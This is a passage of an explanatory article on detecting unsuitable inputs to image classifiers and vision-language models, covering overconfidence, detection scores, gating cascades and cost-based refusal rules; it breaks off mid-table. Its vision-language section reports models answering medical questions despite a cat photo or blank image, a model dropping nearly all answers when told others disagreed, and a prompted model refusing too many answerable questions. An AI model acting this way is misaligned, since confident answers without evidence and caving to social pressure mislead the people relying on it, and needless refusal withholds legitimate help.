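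The proof relies on such a network being made of linear pieces. As long as the same units are inactive, meaning they output zero, the raw scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row of weights for each label. The possible patterns of active and inactive units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with flat sides and no dents. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. Because the regions have no dents, the input cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually reach one that it never leaves.

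In that last region, the raw score for label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the label's row in V. The gaps between the labels' scores therefore grow linearly with α. Suppose the values of v_k · x for three labels are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the constants are all zero. At α = 1 the confidence is 39%, barely above an even split. Scaling up the input adds no new information, but it raises the confidence to 84% at α = 10 and 99.7% at α = 30.

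The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region, since the scores of two labels with the same row would change at the same rate and the gap between them would never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. The result also covers convolutional networks, residual connections and leaky ReLU, a common variant of ReLU. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a standard way to make a classifier less confident, does not prevent the effect, because a larger α offsets the division.

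Some classifiers have low confidence on inputs far from their training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from the distances between the input and the training examples. When the input is far from all the examples, every raw score approaches zero, so each of the K labels gets an output close to 1/K.

### Why photographs need not behave like the limit

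Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values must lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Multiplying the pixel values in a photograph of a keyboard by 30 would require pixels far brighter than white. A keyboard and a leaf are very different objects, but photographs of them use the same range of pixel values, so neither photograph is "far away" in the sense of the proof.

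The same technique can still produce confident errors on valid images. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasing factors until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then brought the pixels back into the valid range, and normally trained networks still gave over 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. However, these images were altered noise, which people are unlikely to upload by accident.

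Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite tendency with more natural changes. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they tested networks on eight datasets, most of them images, with changes such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards a constant. For a classifier, this constant is roughly the share of each label in the training set, which is the best prediction possible without seeing the picture. They trace this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and the network's built-in constants increasingly determine the result.

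This finding is somewhat reassuring, but it may not apply to a keyboard, because Kang and colleagues mainly studied pictures that still had a correct label. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. In addition, the constant prediction has low confidence only if the training labels are reasonably balanced. If 95% of a crop classifier's training pictures showed healthy leaves, a network that fell back on the constant would label the keyboard healthy with 95% confidence.

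### ImageNet networks and the COVID-19 cats

By 2018, Shafaei and colleagues had shown that several popular ImageNet networks could assign arbitrary labels with high confidence to pictures unlike their training data, including pure random noise. Some labels were understandable because the picture contained something similar, but others were entirely wrong.

A better-known example comes from "Can Your AI Differentiate Cats from Covid-19?", a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Improbable Research's *Dead Salmon Spirit* (2020) drew attention to it in June. According to the news item *Cats Cured of Covid*, a standard network trained to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays mistook about 2,500 of 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs for X-rays showing the disease. The researchers' own method made the same error with high confidence on 1,000 of them.

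Improbable Research soon added a note from one of the researchers, who wrote that the study had been retracted and that, contrary to its first page, they had not presented it at a machine learning workshop. The published note gives no reason for the retraction. According to the study's figures, the network wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in only about a tenth of the cat pictures.

*Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis* (Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues, July 2020), by the same team, reports a similar result with images that a hospital could plausibly send to the wrong model. The team retrained the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, using 351 chest X-rays, 275 of them from COVID-19 patients. They then gave it X-rays of shoulders and hands. The standard network labelled many of these with high confidence, and so did two kinds of model designed to estimate their own uncertainty.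 The paper's new method, which compares an image with the training examples and allows for uncertainty about the network's weights, made far fewer confident predictions.

Mallick and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the small training set. Class imbalance may also have contributed, since 78% of the training images were COVID-19 cases. A network that relied on the class proportions in its training data would tend to predict COVID-19 for any unfamiliar image, whether of a shoulder or a cat.

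### Lower on average, but not low enough

Classifiers do tend to be less confident about out-of-distribution pictures. The table gives some of Hein and colleagues' measurements for two normally trained networks. The last column shows how many of the pictures would pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the network's usual test pictures.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average confidence | Share above the threshold |
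|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 95% |
| | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 37.4% |
| | Pictures of clothing | 65.4% | 12.1% |
| | Small grey photographs | 49.2% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 95% |
| | House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| | Objects from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| | Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% |

The digit network behaves much as one would hope, since letters, which resemble digits, often pass, while photographs hardly ever do. The CIFAR-10 network, whose ten classes include cats and trucks, is less confident about all three sets of unsuitable pictures than about CIFAR-10 pictures, but the confidence ranges overlap so much that most of the unsuitable pictures pass. Less related pictures do not always get lower confidence, as this network is more confident on average about house numbers, which benchmarks treat as far OOD for it, than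 about CIFAR-100 objects, which benchmarks treat as near OOD.

A confidence threshold chosen for one classifier also does not transfer to another. When Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, its average confidence on the CIFAR-100 test pictures was 75.1%, lower than the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on pictures of house numbers.

The overlap also occurs with larger pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* evaluated 14 ImageNet models, including designs much newer than those of 2018. Thresholds that accepted 95% of suitable pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of out-of-distribution pictures. Some suitable pictures get low confidence for good reason. If a photograph shows two objects on the list, both labels are correct and the classifier may split its confidence between them, so a strict threshold can reject a picture that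 should have been classified.

Different training can reduce this confidence, but more for some pictures than others. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, searched near each one for the version that produced the highest confidence, and trained the network to give every class equal probability on that version. For the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the average confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3% without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 pictures. On objects from CIFAR-100, the average stayed at 76.4%. Training on noise seems to help little with unlisted objects that share features with the listed ones.

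### Vision-language models and the wrong image

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of labels, so it could respond to a picture of a keyboard by saying that there is no leaf. Models differ widely in whether they do this.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems, five of which were vision-language models. Among their questions were 1,852 that asked whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. In one test, they kept the questions but replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, declined to answer in 1,599 cases (86%), nearly always explaining that the picture showed no chest. The other models behaved differently:

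- Qwen3-VL-32B and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B gave no "Yes" answers, so whenever they answered, they answered "No".
- LLaVA-Med-7B, another medical model, answered "Yes" to the cat just as it had to every X-ray.
- Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87% of the answers it had got right with the real X-rays.

An ordinary classifier in the same test, which received only the image and had no way to decline, reported the finding in 84.0% of cases. Because the cat photograph was always the same and the classifier computes one score per finding, it essentially repeated one answer for each finding. The 84.0% therefore does not measure its error rate on unrelated photographs in general. The counts for the other models also come from a single photograph.

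If a pneumonia classifier answers "no" for a photograph of a cat, the answer is literally true, but in a patient's record it would look like a normal result. An unsuitable image can therefore cause false reassurance as well as a false alarm.

Gemma also declined less reliably when the images were less recognisable. It declined only 840 of the 1,852 questions (45%) when Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with noise, but all of them when there was no image. The standard prompt asked for a single word, so Gemma declined without being invited to.

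The models answer anyway partly because the text often suggests an answer. A medical language model that received only the questions scored 55.3% on Lotfinia and colleagues' full set, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral with the images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%). Some of these answers were presumably lucky guesses, but a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing over declining.

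The text can outweigh a real image too. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced X-rays with those of patients who had the opposite diagnosis and left the written clinical history unchanged. MedGemma's accuracy fell only from 76% to 72%. This resembles a chest X-ray filed under the wrong name, where the image itself looks suitable.

A model may notice a problem with an image and still answer. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested a model on 60 questions from an Italian state medical examination, with a blank placeholder instead of each image. The model pointed out the blank image in 35 cases but declined to answer in only four to six. When told that others agreed on a different answer, it abandoned 98.1% of the answers it had given with a blank image and 94.4% of those it had given with the real one, a difference too small to tell the two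 apart. How firmly the model kept to an answer was therefore a poor guide to whether it had been given a usable image, as a classifier's confidence is.

A response can contain both a warning and an answer, so *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) proposes recording such mixed responses separately. Whether a model refuses can also depend on the type of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) reports tests in which models received questions but no image. Three models never refused, while Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count objects.

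Commercial models also vary. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that could not be answered from the accompanying picture. Each model's score, out of 100, averages how often it refused and how well it justified its responses. On yes-or-no questions about background missing from the picture, such as a place or a time, GPT-4o scored 54, Claude-Opus-4.6 31, Gemini-3.1-Pro 21 and the older open model LLaVA-1.5 only 3. GPT-4o is the oldest of the three commercial models, so newer models do not always score higher. These results are only indirect evidence about wrong uploads, because the questions test whether a model detects missing information rather than an unrelated picture.

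When Zhu and colleagues instructed Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse unanswerable questions, it handled those questions better but did worse on answerable ones, apparently because it refused too many. Asking it to reason step by step before answering gave a better balance between the two. They also trained three small models on examples of proper refusals. The models' scores for justifying their refusals rose by 6 to 14 points out of 100, but their scores on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, fell by about 4 to 5 points.

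## How well each kind can be detected

A classifier can refuse unsuitable pictures only if some measurement separates them from suitable ones. Most detection methods compute a score s(x) for each picture x and accept the picture if s(x) ≥ τ, where the developer chooses the threshold τ. A higher threshold rejects more unsuitable pictures but also more suitable ones.

To compare methods, researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of suitable pictures, then measure the pass rate, which is the share of out-of-distribution pictures it also accepts. A perfect detector has a pass rate of 0%, and one that guesses has a pass rate of 95%. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random suitable picture scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

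### Confidence and raw scores

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, but it can't separate the rusty leaf from the keyboard in the invented example, because both pictures get 95.4%. Two other methods use the raw scores z₁ to z_K before softmax removes their overall level. Max-logit takes the largest of them, and the energy score is log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)). The leaf has a max-logit of 12 and an energy score of 12.05, while the keyboard has 2 and 2.05, so a threshold of 7 on either score would reject the keyboard and accept the leaf.

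However, training does not guarantee such a gap. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives results for several networks trained on ImageNet. For one of them, the average pass rate on near-OOD pictures was 81.9% with plain confidence and 93.2% with the energy score, which is hardly better than guessing.

*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2023) describes ODIN, a method that tries to make confidence more informative in two steps. ODIN divides the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax, and it changes the picture's pixels very slightly in a direction meant to raise the confidence. Confidence should rise more for suitable pictures than for unsuitable ones.

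None of these scores needs extra training. They work well for pictures that have little in common with any listed class, but are less reliable for pictures related to the listed classes, such as those of unlisted plants in the Pl@ntNet contest.

### Distance from the training pictures

Just before its last layer, a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, called features. A distance-based detector compares them with the features of the training pictures. For the Mahalanobis distance, the developer computes the average features μ_c of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary within the classes. The squared distance between class c and a picture with features φ is

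d_c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c).

The detector refuses the picture if even the smallest of these distances is too large.

The matrix gives less weight to a difference if the training pictures often differ in the same way. Suppose one feature measures the brightness of a leaf and has a standard deviation of 2, while another measures its veins and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two vary independently, a difference of one unit from the average adds 1/4 to the squared distance when it is in brightness and 4 when it is in the veins.

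A picture of a keyboard should be far from every crop disease class, provided that the features distinguish keyboards from leaves. Related pictures are harder to detect, because a network may never have needed features that separate them from the listed classes. A variant called relative Mahalanobis also subtracts the picture's distance to the average of all training pictures. It still let through 65.4% of near-OOD pictures on the network for which the energy score let through 93.2%.

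### Training on unsuitable pictures

Developers can also collect unsuitable pictures and train on them. If they add an "unknown" label, the classifier refuses a picture whenever that label scores highest. Outlier exposure instead keeps the original labels and teaches the network to favour none of them when a picture is unsuitable. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues retrained the monument app's style classifier this way, with the loss

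L = L_in + λ · KL(p ‖ u).

L_in is the usual loss on monuments in the listed styles. In the second term, p is the network's output for a monument in another style, u gives each of the K labels probability 1/K, and λ is a weight, here 0.5. KL measures how far p is from u. It equals log K − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the output is spread. With four styles, an even output has an entropy of 1.39 and adds nothing to the loss. An output of 97% for one style and 1% for each of the others has an entropy of 0.17 and a KL of 1.22. After training, the detector rejects pictures for which the network's output has high entropy.

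Both approaches suit misunderstandings that the developers can foresee, since they can collect pictures of office blocks or churches in other styles. A user who selects the wrong image by mistake can submit almost any picture on their phone, and no training set will cover them all.

A detector may also learn to recognise the particular collection of unsuitable pictures it was given. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested this by fitting detectors to the features of 11 ImageNet networks. A simple linear detector reached an average AUROC of 98.9% when fitted and tested on different pictures from the same out-of-distribution dataset, but only 91.7% when fitted on the other datasets and tested on one it had never seen. A score that used no unsuitable pictures reached 89.1%, so most of the linear detector's advantage over that score disappeared on unseen datasets.

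On CIFAR-100 networks, the fitted detector fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% achieved by the unfitted score. Lee and Kang also found that choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not worsen detection. They left the classifiers unchanged, so outlier exposure, which retrains the network, may behave differently.

### A gate before the classifier

Warden suggested that the crop-disease app check for leaves with a separate model, or gate, trained on leaves and a random selection of other photographs. If the gate found nothing that could be a plant, the app would stop and report that it had found no crops. Warden thought this might be enough because leaves look so different from most other scenes, but reports no test.

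Unlike an "unknown" label, a gate leaves the classifier unchanged. The developers can add thousands of keyboards, shoes and receipts to the gate's training set without changing how the disease model scores a leaf, so a gate suits dissimilar-context inputs. However, a leaf from an unlisted crop will pass, because the gate correctly identifies it as a leaf. To reject it, the developers need another gate with a narrower test.

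### Four gates for the monument app

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues built such a series for MonuMAI and call the method SeNeDiF-OOD. A picture reaches the style classifier's answer only if it passes four gates:

1. The photograph gate should stop anything other than an ordinary colour photograph. It uses AdaScale-A, a method that rescales a network's internal signals before scoring its output, with a network pretrained on ImageNet.
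2. The building gate is a two-class model, trained on 50,000 pictures of buildings and 50,000 of other things. A keyboard should pass the photograph gate and stop here.
3. The monument gate, also a two-class model, should stop an office block.
4. The style gate is the retrained style classifier with a threshold on its entropy. It should stop a Romanesque church.

| Gate | Suitable pictures passed | Unsuitable pictures stopped |
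|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 97.8% | 90.3% |
| Building | 98.0% | About 87% |
| Monument | 94.2% of listed styles, 91.8% of others | 94.9% |
| Style | 81.2% | Unclear |

The 87% follows from the gate's stated precision, recall and accuracy. Its errors include fountains and groups of statues, which it took for buildings.

The style gate causes most of the false rejections. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues set its threshold to accept 95% of the listed-style pictures they used for calibration, but it accepted only 81.2% in the test, probably because the test pictures were more varied. According to the paper, the monuments that the cascade wrongly rejects are mostly partly hidden or photographed from unusual positions, so the style gate may be rejecting pictures of listed styles because of how the monument appears in the photograph.

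The full test used 6,354 images, of which 1,038 showed monuments in the listed styles. Precision, the share of accepted images that show a listed style, rose from 0.413 with the original app to 0.882 with the gates. Recall, the share of listed-style monuments that the system accepts, fell from 0.899 to 0.763. With the gates, the system accepted about 106 unsuitable images, down from about 1,326, but wrongly refused about 247 monuments, up from about 105.

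Precision rose so much partly because 84% of the test images were unsuitable. If 10% of real uploads were unsuitable and each system kept the same error rates, precision would rise only from 97.0% to 99.7%. The gates would still refuse 24% of the good photographs, compared with 10% for the original app. The real share of unsuitable uploads is unknown, so the benefit to MonuMAI's users is hard to judge.

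The original app is also a fairly weak baseline, because it was not designed to detect unsuitable pictures and refuses one only if its object detector finds no architectural elements. Even so, its AUROC was 92.7%, compared with 96.4% for the cascade. A stricter threshold would have raised the original app's precision too, with some loss of recall, but Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues do not compare the systems at equal recall. They also do not try replacing the four gates with one modern detector, so we cannot tell how much using gates in series contributes.

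The photograph gate's 90.3% result may overstate how well it would stop screenshots or scanned documents, which people are more likely to upload by accident. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues set the gate up with handwritten digits and close-ups of textures as its examples of unsuitable images, and the test set also contains digits and textures. Lee and Kang's results suggest that a detector can score much higher on familiar kinds of outlier than on new ones.

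The style gate's stated accuracy of 92.45% is inconsistent with its stated recall, precision and test set. The paper describes a test on the 1,038 monuments in listed styles and 781 in other styles. With a recall of 0.812 and a precision of 0.785, the gate would have accepted about 843 of the monuments in listed styles and 231 of the others, which gives an accuracy of about 77%.

The three figures would agree if about 18% of the test pictures had listed styles, which is close to the 16% in the full test set but far from the 57% in the stated subset. The results for the whole cascade also cast doubt on the style gate's figures, because they imply that only about 106 unsuitable pictures of any kind got through. That is hard to reconcile with 231 getting past the style gate alone, since the monument gate stops only about 8% of monuments in unlisted styles. The style gate may well be better at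 stopping Romanesque churches than its own figures suggest, but the paper gives no reliable rate.

### Unlisted hardware and photographs without hardware

*E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, November 2026) allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of picture. Its dataset consists of photographs of data-centre hardware, mostly from online shops, auctions and archives. The paper's classifiers choose among 24 types of part, such as hard drives and network cards, and a "none" label.

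Human annotators chose "none" for 2,061 of the 9,761 test images. Of these, 841 showed no hardware, 1,146 showed hardware outside the list (such as a laptop or a router, according to the annotators' instructions), and 74 were undetermined. The images without hardware are similar in content to dissimilar-context inputs, and those with unlisted hardware to similar-context inputs, although nobody had sent them to a classifier by mistake.

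Five trained classifiers rejected, on average, 46.8% of the images without hardware and 25.9% of the images with unlisted hardware. Qwen3.5, a vision-language model that received written definitions of the labels but no training on the task, rejected 29.4% and 16.6%, respectively. Unlisted hardware was harder to detect for both the classifiers and Qwen3.5, but even the images without hardware got a hardware label more than half the time.

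Noisy labels explain part of this. Qwen3.5 also labelled the training images, and it had named a part for about four out of five test images that annotators marked "none". The classifiers therefore learned from labels with the same weakness. Most of the "none" pictures in the training set probably showed things such as furniture, vehicles and tools, so the classifiers had few chances to learn to refuse a router. Training on the "none" pictures still helped. When Lobandi and colleagues removed them, one classifier's accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points.

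The test images were also harder than average. Lobandi and colleagues drew nearly all of them from pictures that models had labelled as one of the 24 classes, so a photograph without hardware usually entered the test only if it had been mislabelled. Ordinary pictures of furniture should be easier to reject. The selection is especially unfavourable to Qwen3.5 because its own mistakes helped determine which images were included.

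People found the boundary difficult too. Lobandi and colleagues compared two annotators' answers and found that one had marked "none" for only 62.3% of the images that the other had marked "none".

### Near and far pictures on ImageNet

Earlier benchmarks showed that how well a method detects new classes depends heavily on the network. In the BROAD benchmark of 2023, Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested a version of the Mahalanobis method with two ImageNet networks. Its AUROC on novel classes was 97.4% with a vision transformer and 72.3% with the older ResNet-50. On photographs that showed several listed objects at once, its AUROC was 63.4% with the transformer and 38.9% with ResNet-50, which is worse than guessing.

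Networks have improved since then. The table gives pass rates on five standard test sets. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists these sets and their groups in the OpenOOD benchmark. The figures for EVA02-L, a large and accurate ImageNet classifier, come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). Those for Swin-T, a smaller network, come from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and use the method proposed there.

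| Test set | Group | EVA02-L, best of 21 methods | Swin-T, Vendi Novelty Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 42.9% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 41.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 70.0% |

Far pictures are mostly easier to detect, though both networks accepted slightly more of the textures than of the near pictures in NINCO. Some older test sets contain objects that are on ImageNet's list, and accepting those is correct. Every picture in NINCO was checked to avoid this. The EVA02-L column is somewhat optimistic because it shows whichever of the 21 methods did best on each set, while a developer has to choose one before the pictures arrive.

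Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a much harder test from ImageNet's validation pictures, some of which show nothing on ImageNet's list of classes. Annotators examined 2,597 doubtful pictures, and the team kept 655 with an identifiable, unlisted object. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. With the best method, EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of these pictures. This is probably close to the worst case for related pictures, because people had once approved the wrong labels.

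Naming the likely errors in advance can help. A detector based on a model such as CLIP can compare a picture both with the listed names and with a set of negative labels, the names of things that are not on the list. For a picture x and a label t, let a(x, t) = e^(sim(x, t)/0.01), where sim is the similarity between the two. If A is the sum of these values over the listed names and B is the sum over the negative labels, the score is

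s(x) = A / (A + B).

Suppose the barb has a similarity of 0.30 with "electric ray" and 0.33 with the negative label "Denison barb", and the other labels hardly matter. B is about 20 times A, so the score is only 5%. Without the negative label, the detector would have compared the fish only with the names on the list.

The choice of negative labels strongly affects the pass rate. The best image model that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had a pass rate of 68.9% on the difficult pictures when the negative labels were 5,000 words from WordNet, a large dictionary database. The rate fell to 51.3% when a language model suggested 20 close relatives of each listed class as labels. It was 6.0% with the correct names of the unlisted objects, so the image model could tell the objects apart when it had the right names.

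This approach may suit misunderstandings well, since the developers of a monument app can guess that people will send office blocks and Romanesque churches, but it is still weaker on near pictures. A more careful way of selecting the negative texts, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), had pass rates of 18.2% on Textures, 60.9% on NINCO and 70.0% on SSB-hard.

Some out-of-distribution images do little harm when they go undetected. Recalcati and colleagues gave a scene classifier a photograph from ImageNet's "alp" class, which the classifier had no label for, and it answered "mountain". Under most benchmarks' rules, the detector should have rejected the image, but few users would complain about the answer.

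### What the better scores measure

A method can score higher on benchmarks without being better at detecting new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) examined this in *ImageNet-OOD* with 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. They took the images from the larger collection that those 1,000 classes also come from, so that they would differ from ImageNet's images in content but as little as possible in appearance.

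They then compared plain confidence with eight newer methods on 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from another source, confidence had an AUROC of 84.6% and the best newer method, ASH-B, had 90.1%. On the new test set, confidence reached 79.8%, ASH-B 79.5% and the Mahalanobis distance 64.8%, and no method beat confidence by a full percentage point.

One reason is that the newer methods are very sensitive to changes in appearance. In an example from *ImageNet-OOD*, the classifier recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and a method called ViM ranked the picture above 99% of the unlisted pictures. After the researchers zoomed in, the classifier was still 98% confident that it was an ostrich, but ViM ranked it above only 61.6% of them. A badly framed photograph of the right subject could easily be ranked lower in the same way.

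Another possible explanation for max-logit's small gain is that it gives misclassified in-distribution images higher scores. Suppose a classifier labels one leaf correctly and another wrongly, and then receives a keyboard. If the keyboard scores below the correctly labelled leaf but above the other one, the detector has an AUROC of 50%, because it ranked one of the two leaf–keyboard pairs correctly. A second method could reach 100% by raising the misclassified leaf's score above the keyboard's. It would be no better at recognising keyboards, and it would let through a leaf with the wrong diagnosis.

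Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found this pattern in the real scores. Max-logit ranked the unlisted pictures almost the same as confidence did, but it ranked misclassified ImageNet pictures higher. When the goal was instead to catch every wrong answer, whatever its cause, confidence had an AUROC of 86.9% and max-logit 84.1%.

The networks in that study are older than EVA02-L. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks, most of them newer, on their difficult pictures and found that versions of the Mahalanobis method worked best for six, though often by a small margin. A developer who wants fewer wrong answers, not just a higher benchmark score, should therefore include plain confidence in the comparison and also count misclassified suitable pictures as errors.

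### Why a batch test cannot stop one picture

The methods so far judge each picture separately. Sun and Lampert instead compare the confidence scores of a whole batch with those from a reference set. Let F(c) be the share of reference pictures with confidence of at most c, and F_m(c) the same share in a batch of m pictures. Their test, KS(conf), uses the largest difference between the two,

D = max |F_m(c) − F(c)|,

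taken over all values of c, and raises an alarm if D is too large to be a likely result of chance.

One keyboard among 1,000 pictures can change F_m by at most 1/1,000. At the usual 5% significance level, with a large reference set, the alarm threshold for a batch of this size is about 1.36/√1,000, or 0.043, so the keyboard's effect is far too small to trigger the alarm on its own. With a batch of one, the test could detect only an unusually high or low confidence, and, as with any other threshold, reducing missed pictures would increase false alarms.

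A batch that sets off the alarm may still contain mostly suitable pictures, and the test does not identify the unsuitable ones. Sun and Lampert also designed the test to be passive, so it alerts an operator but does not change the classifier's answers. The person who sent the picture of the keyboard has already received a diagnosis by the time the operator is alerted.

With larger batches, the test can detect smaller changes without raising more false alarms, so it is better suited to misunderstandings that many people share. If a travel website recommended MonuMAI for identifying modern architecture, office blocks might suddenly make up a fifth of the uploads. The test could detect this within a few hundred pictures if the app's confidence on office blocks differed enough from its confidence on cathedrals.

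## Whether a model should refuse, and what makes a refusal graceful

A detector only scores a picture, and the developers still have to decide what the app does when the score is low. It can withhold the label, show the label with a warning, or ask for another picture. The argument for withholding the label has five premises:

1. No label on the list is right for the picture.
2. Somebody may act on a confident label.
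3. A wrong answer costs more than a refusal.
4. Senders can correct the error once they know about it.
5. The detector refuses few suitable pictures.

### Testing the premises

A crop-disease app has no correct label for a photo of a keyboard. A classifier also rarely has a correct label for a picture that is related to its subject but outside its set of labels, though a wrong label may then be close enough to help. For example, the scene classifier that Recalcati and colleagues tested called an alp a mountain. If a plant app has no label for a garden geranium and names a wild relative, the gardener learns roughly what the plant is. But a similar error could lead someone looking for edible plants to eat a poisonous one.

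Whether people act on a wrong label depends partly on whether they can see that it is wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which people followed a model's incorrect recommendation. The paper's own cases are decisions about credit and reoffending, where nobody can check the prediction at the time. But a user can see at a glance that the label "rust" is wrong for a picture of a keyboard. An unrelated picture is more dangerous in a hospital, where a report of lung disease may enter a patient's record before anyone notices that the X-ray shows a knee.

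People who send a related picture usually cannot check the label, because they asked the app to tell them something they did not know. A false low-risk rating from a skin app could therefore lead a patient to cancel a doctor's appointment. Many participants in the Dutch pilot said they would have cancelled theirs after a reassuring result.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the classifier is used. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues note that hospital screening programmes often accept false alarms to avoid missing disease, as long as follow-up is cheap and safe. If a result could lead to an invasive procedure, hospitals often try to minimise false alarms instead. A tourist asking about a building's architectural style loses little from either a wrong answer or a refusal.

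Refusing an unsuitable picture does little harm for either kind of accidental input. The person who tapped the wrong thumbnail loses a few seconds, and the person with the office block loses an answer that would have been wrong anyway. Most of the harm comes from refusing suitable pictures, and a detector makes this error more often when the unsuitable pictures are closely related to the suitable ones.

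Senders of unrelated pictures can also correct the error more easily, because they often have the right picture on the same phone. The person with the office block has no better picture to send and can only learn that the app does not cover the building. Even people with the right subject in front of them do not always try again. In the study *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma*, people treated for melanoma sent in photographs of their skin. Staff asked for further photographs on 111 occasions and received them on 48 but not on 61. Most of the original pictures were blurred, not unrelated, and staff asked for more only after reviewing them. An automatic message might get a better response while the user still has the phone in hand.

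Detection is more accurate for unrelated pictures than for related ones. In the monument app, most false rejections came from the style gate. The case for refusing unrelated pictures is therefore strong, although their wrong labels do little harm when a person is looking. Wrong labels for related pictures are more likely to mislead, but a detector can catch them only by refusing more good pictures.

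### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, from 1970, specifies when refusing is cheaper than answering. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, a wrong answer costs 1, a refusal costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If p is the probability that the best label is right, an answer has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore refuse when

p ≤ 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example, which puts the threshold at 80%, so the classifier should answer whether p is 88% or 96%. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the doctor, c is 0.01 and a skin app should answer only when p is above 99%. If a wrong style is only twice as bad as no style, c is 0.5 and a monument app can answer whenever p is above 50%.

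The rule requires the true probability that the label is right, which softmax does not provide. In the invented example, the keyboard picture's softmax score of 95.4% for rust would pass the 80% threshold, although none of the labels is right. If q is the probability that a picture is out of scope, the probability that the label is right is (1 − q) × 0.954. If a gate put q at 90% for the keyboard, this probability would be 9.5%, so the app should refuse. If it put q at 1% for the leaf, the probability would be 94.4%, so the app should answer.

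In practice, developers have only estimates of p and q. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others, who showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A monument app could then be stricter about "Gothic" than about "Baroque" if it labeled many Romanesque churches "Gothic".

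A single cost c also hides the difference between refusing a keyboard and refusing a leaf. Let W be the cost of accepting an unsuitable picture and R the cost of refusing a suitable one. Leaving aside the classifier's mistakes on suitable pictures, a refusal is worthwhile when

q × W > (1 − q) × R.

If accepting an unsuitable picture is as bad as refusing a suitable one, the app should refuse only pictures that are more likely than not to be unsuitable. If it is ten times as bad, the app should refuse any picture with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being unsuitable.

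### A thousand uploads to the monument app

The same trade-off applies to a whole stream of uploads. The following calculation uses test results from Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues but does not appear in their paper. On the 5,316 out-of-distribution test images, the original MonuMAI app accepted about 25% and the version with four gates about 2%. On the 1,038 suitable images, the original refused 10.1% and the gated version 23.8%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real uploads are unsuitable and these rates stay the same.

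| | Original app | With four gates |
|---|---|---|
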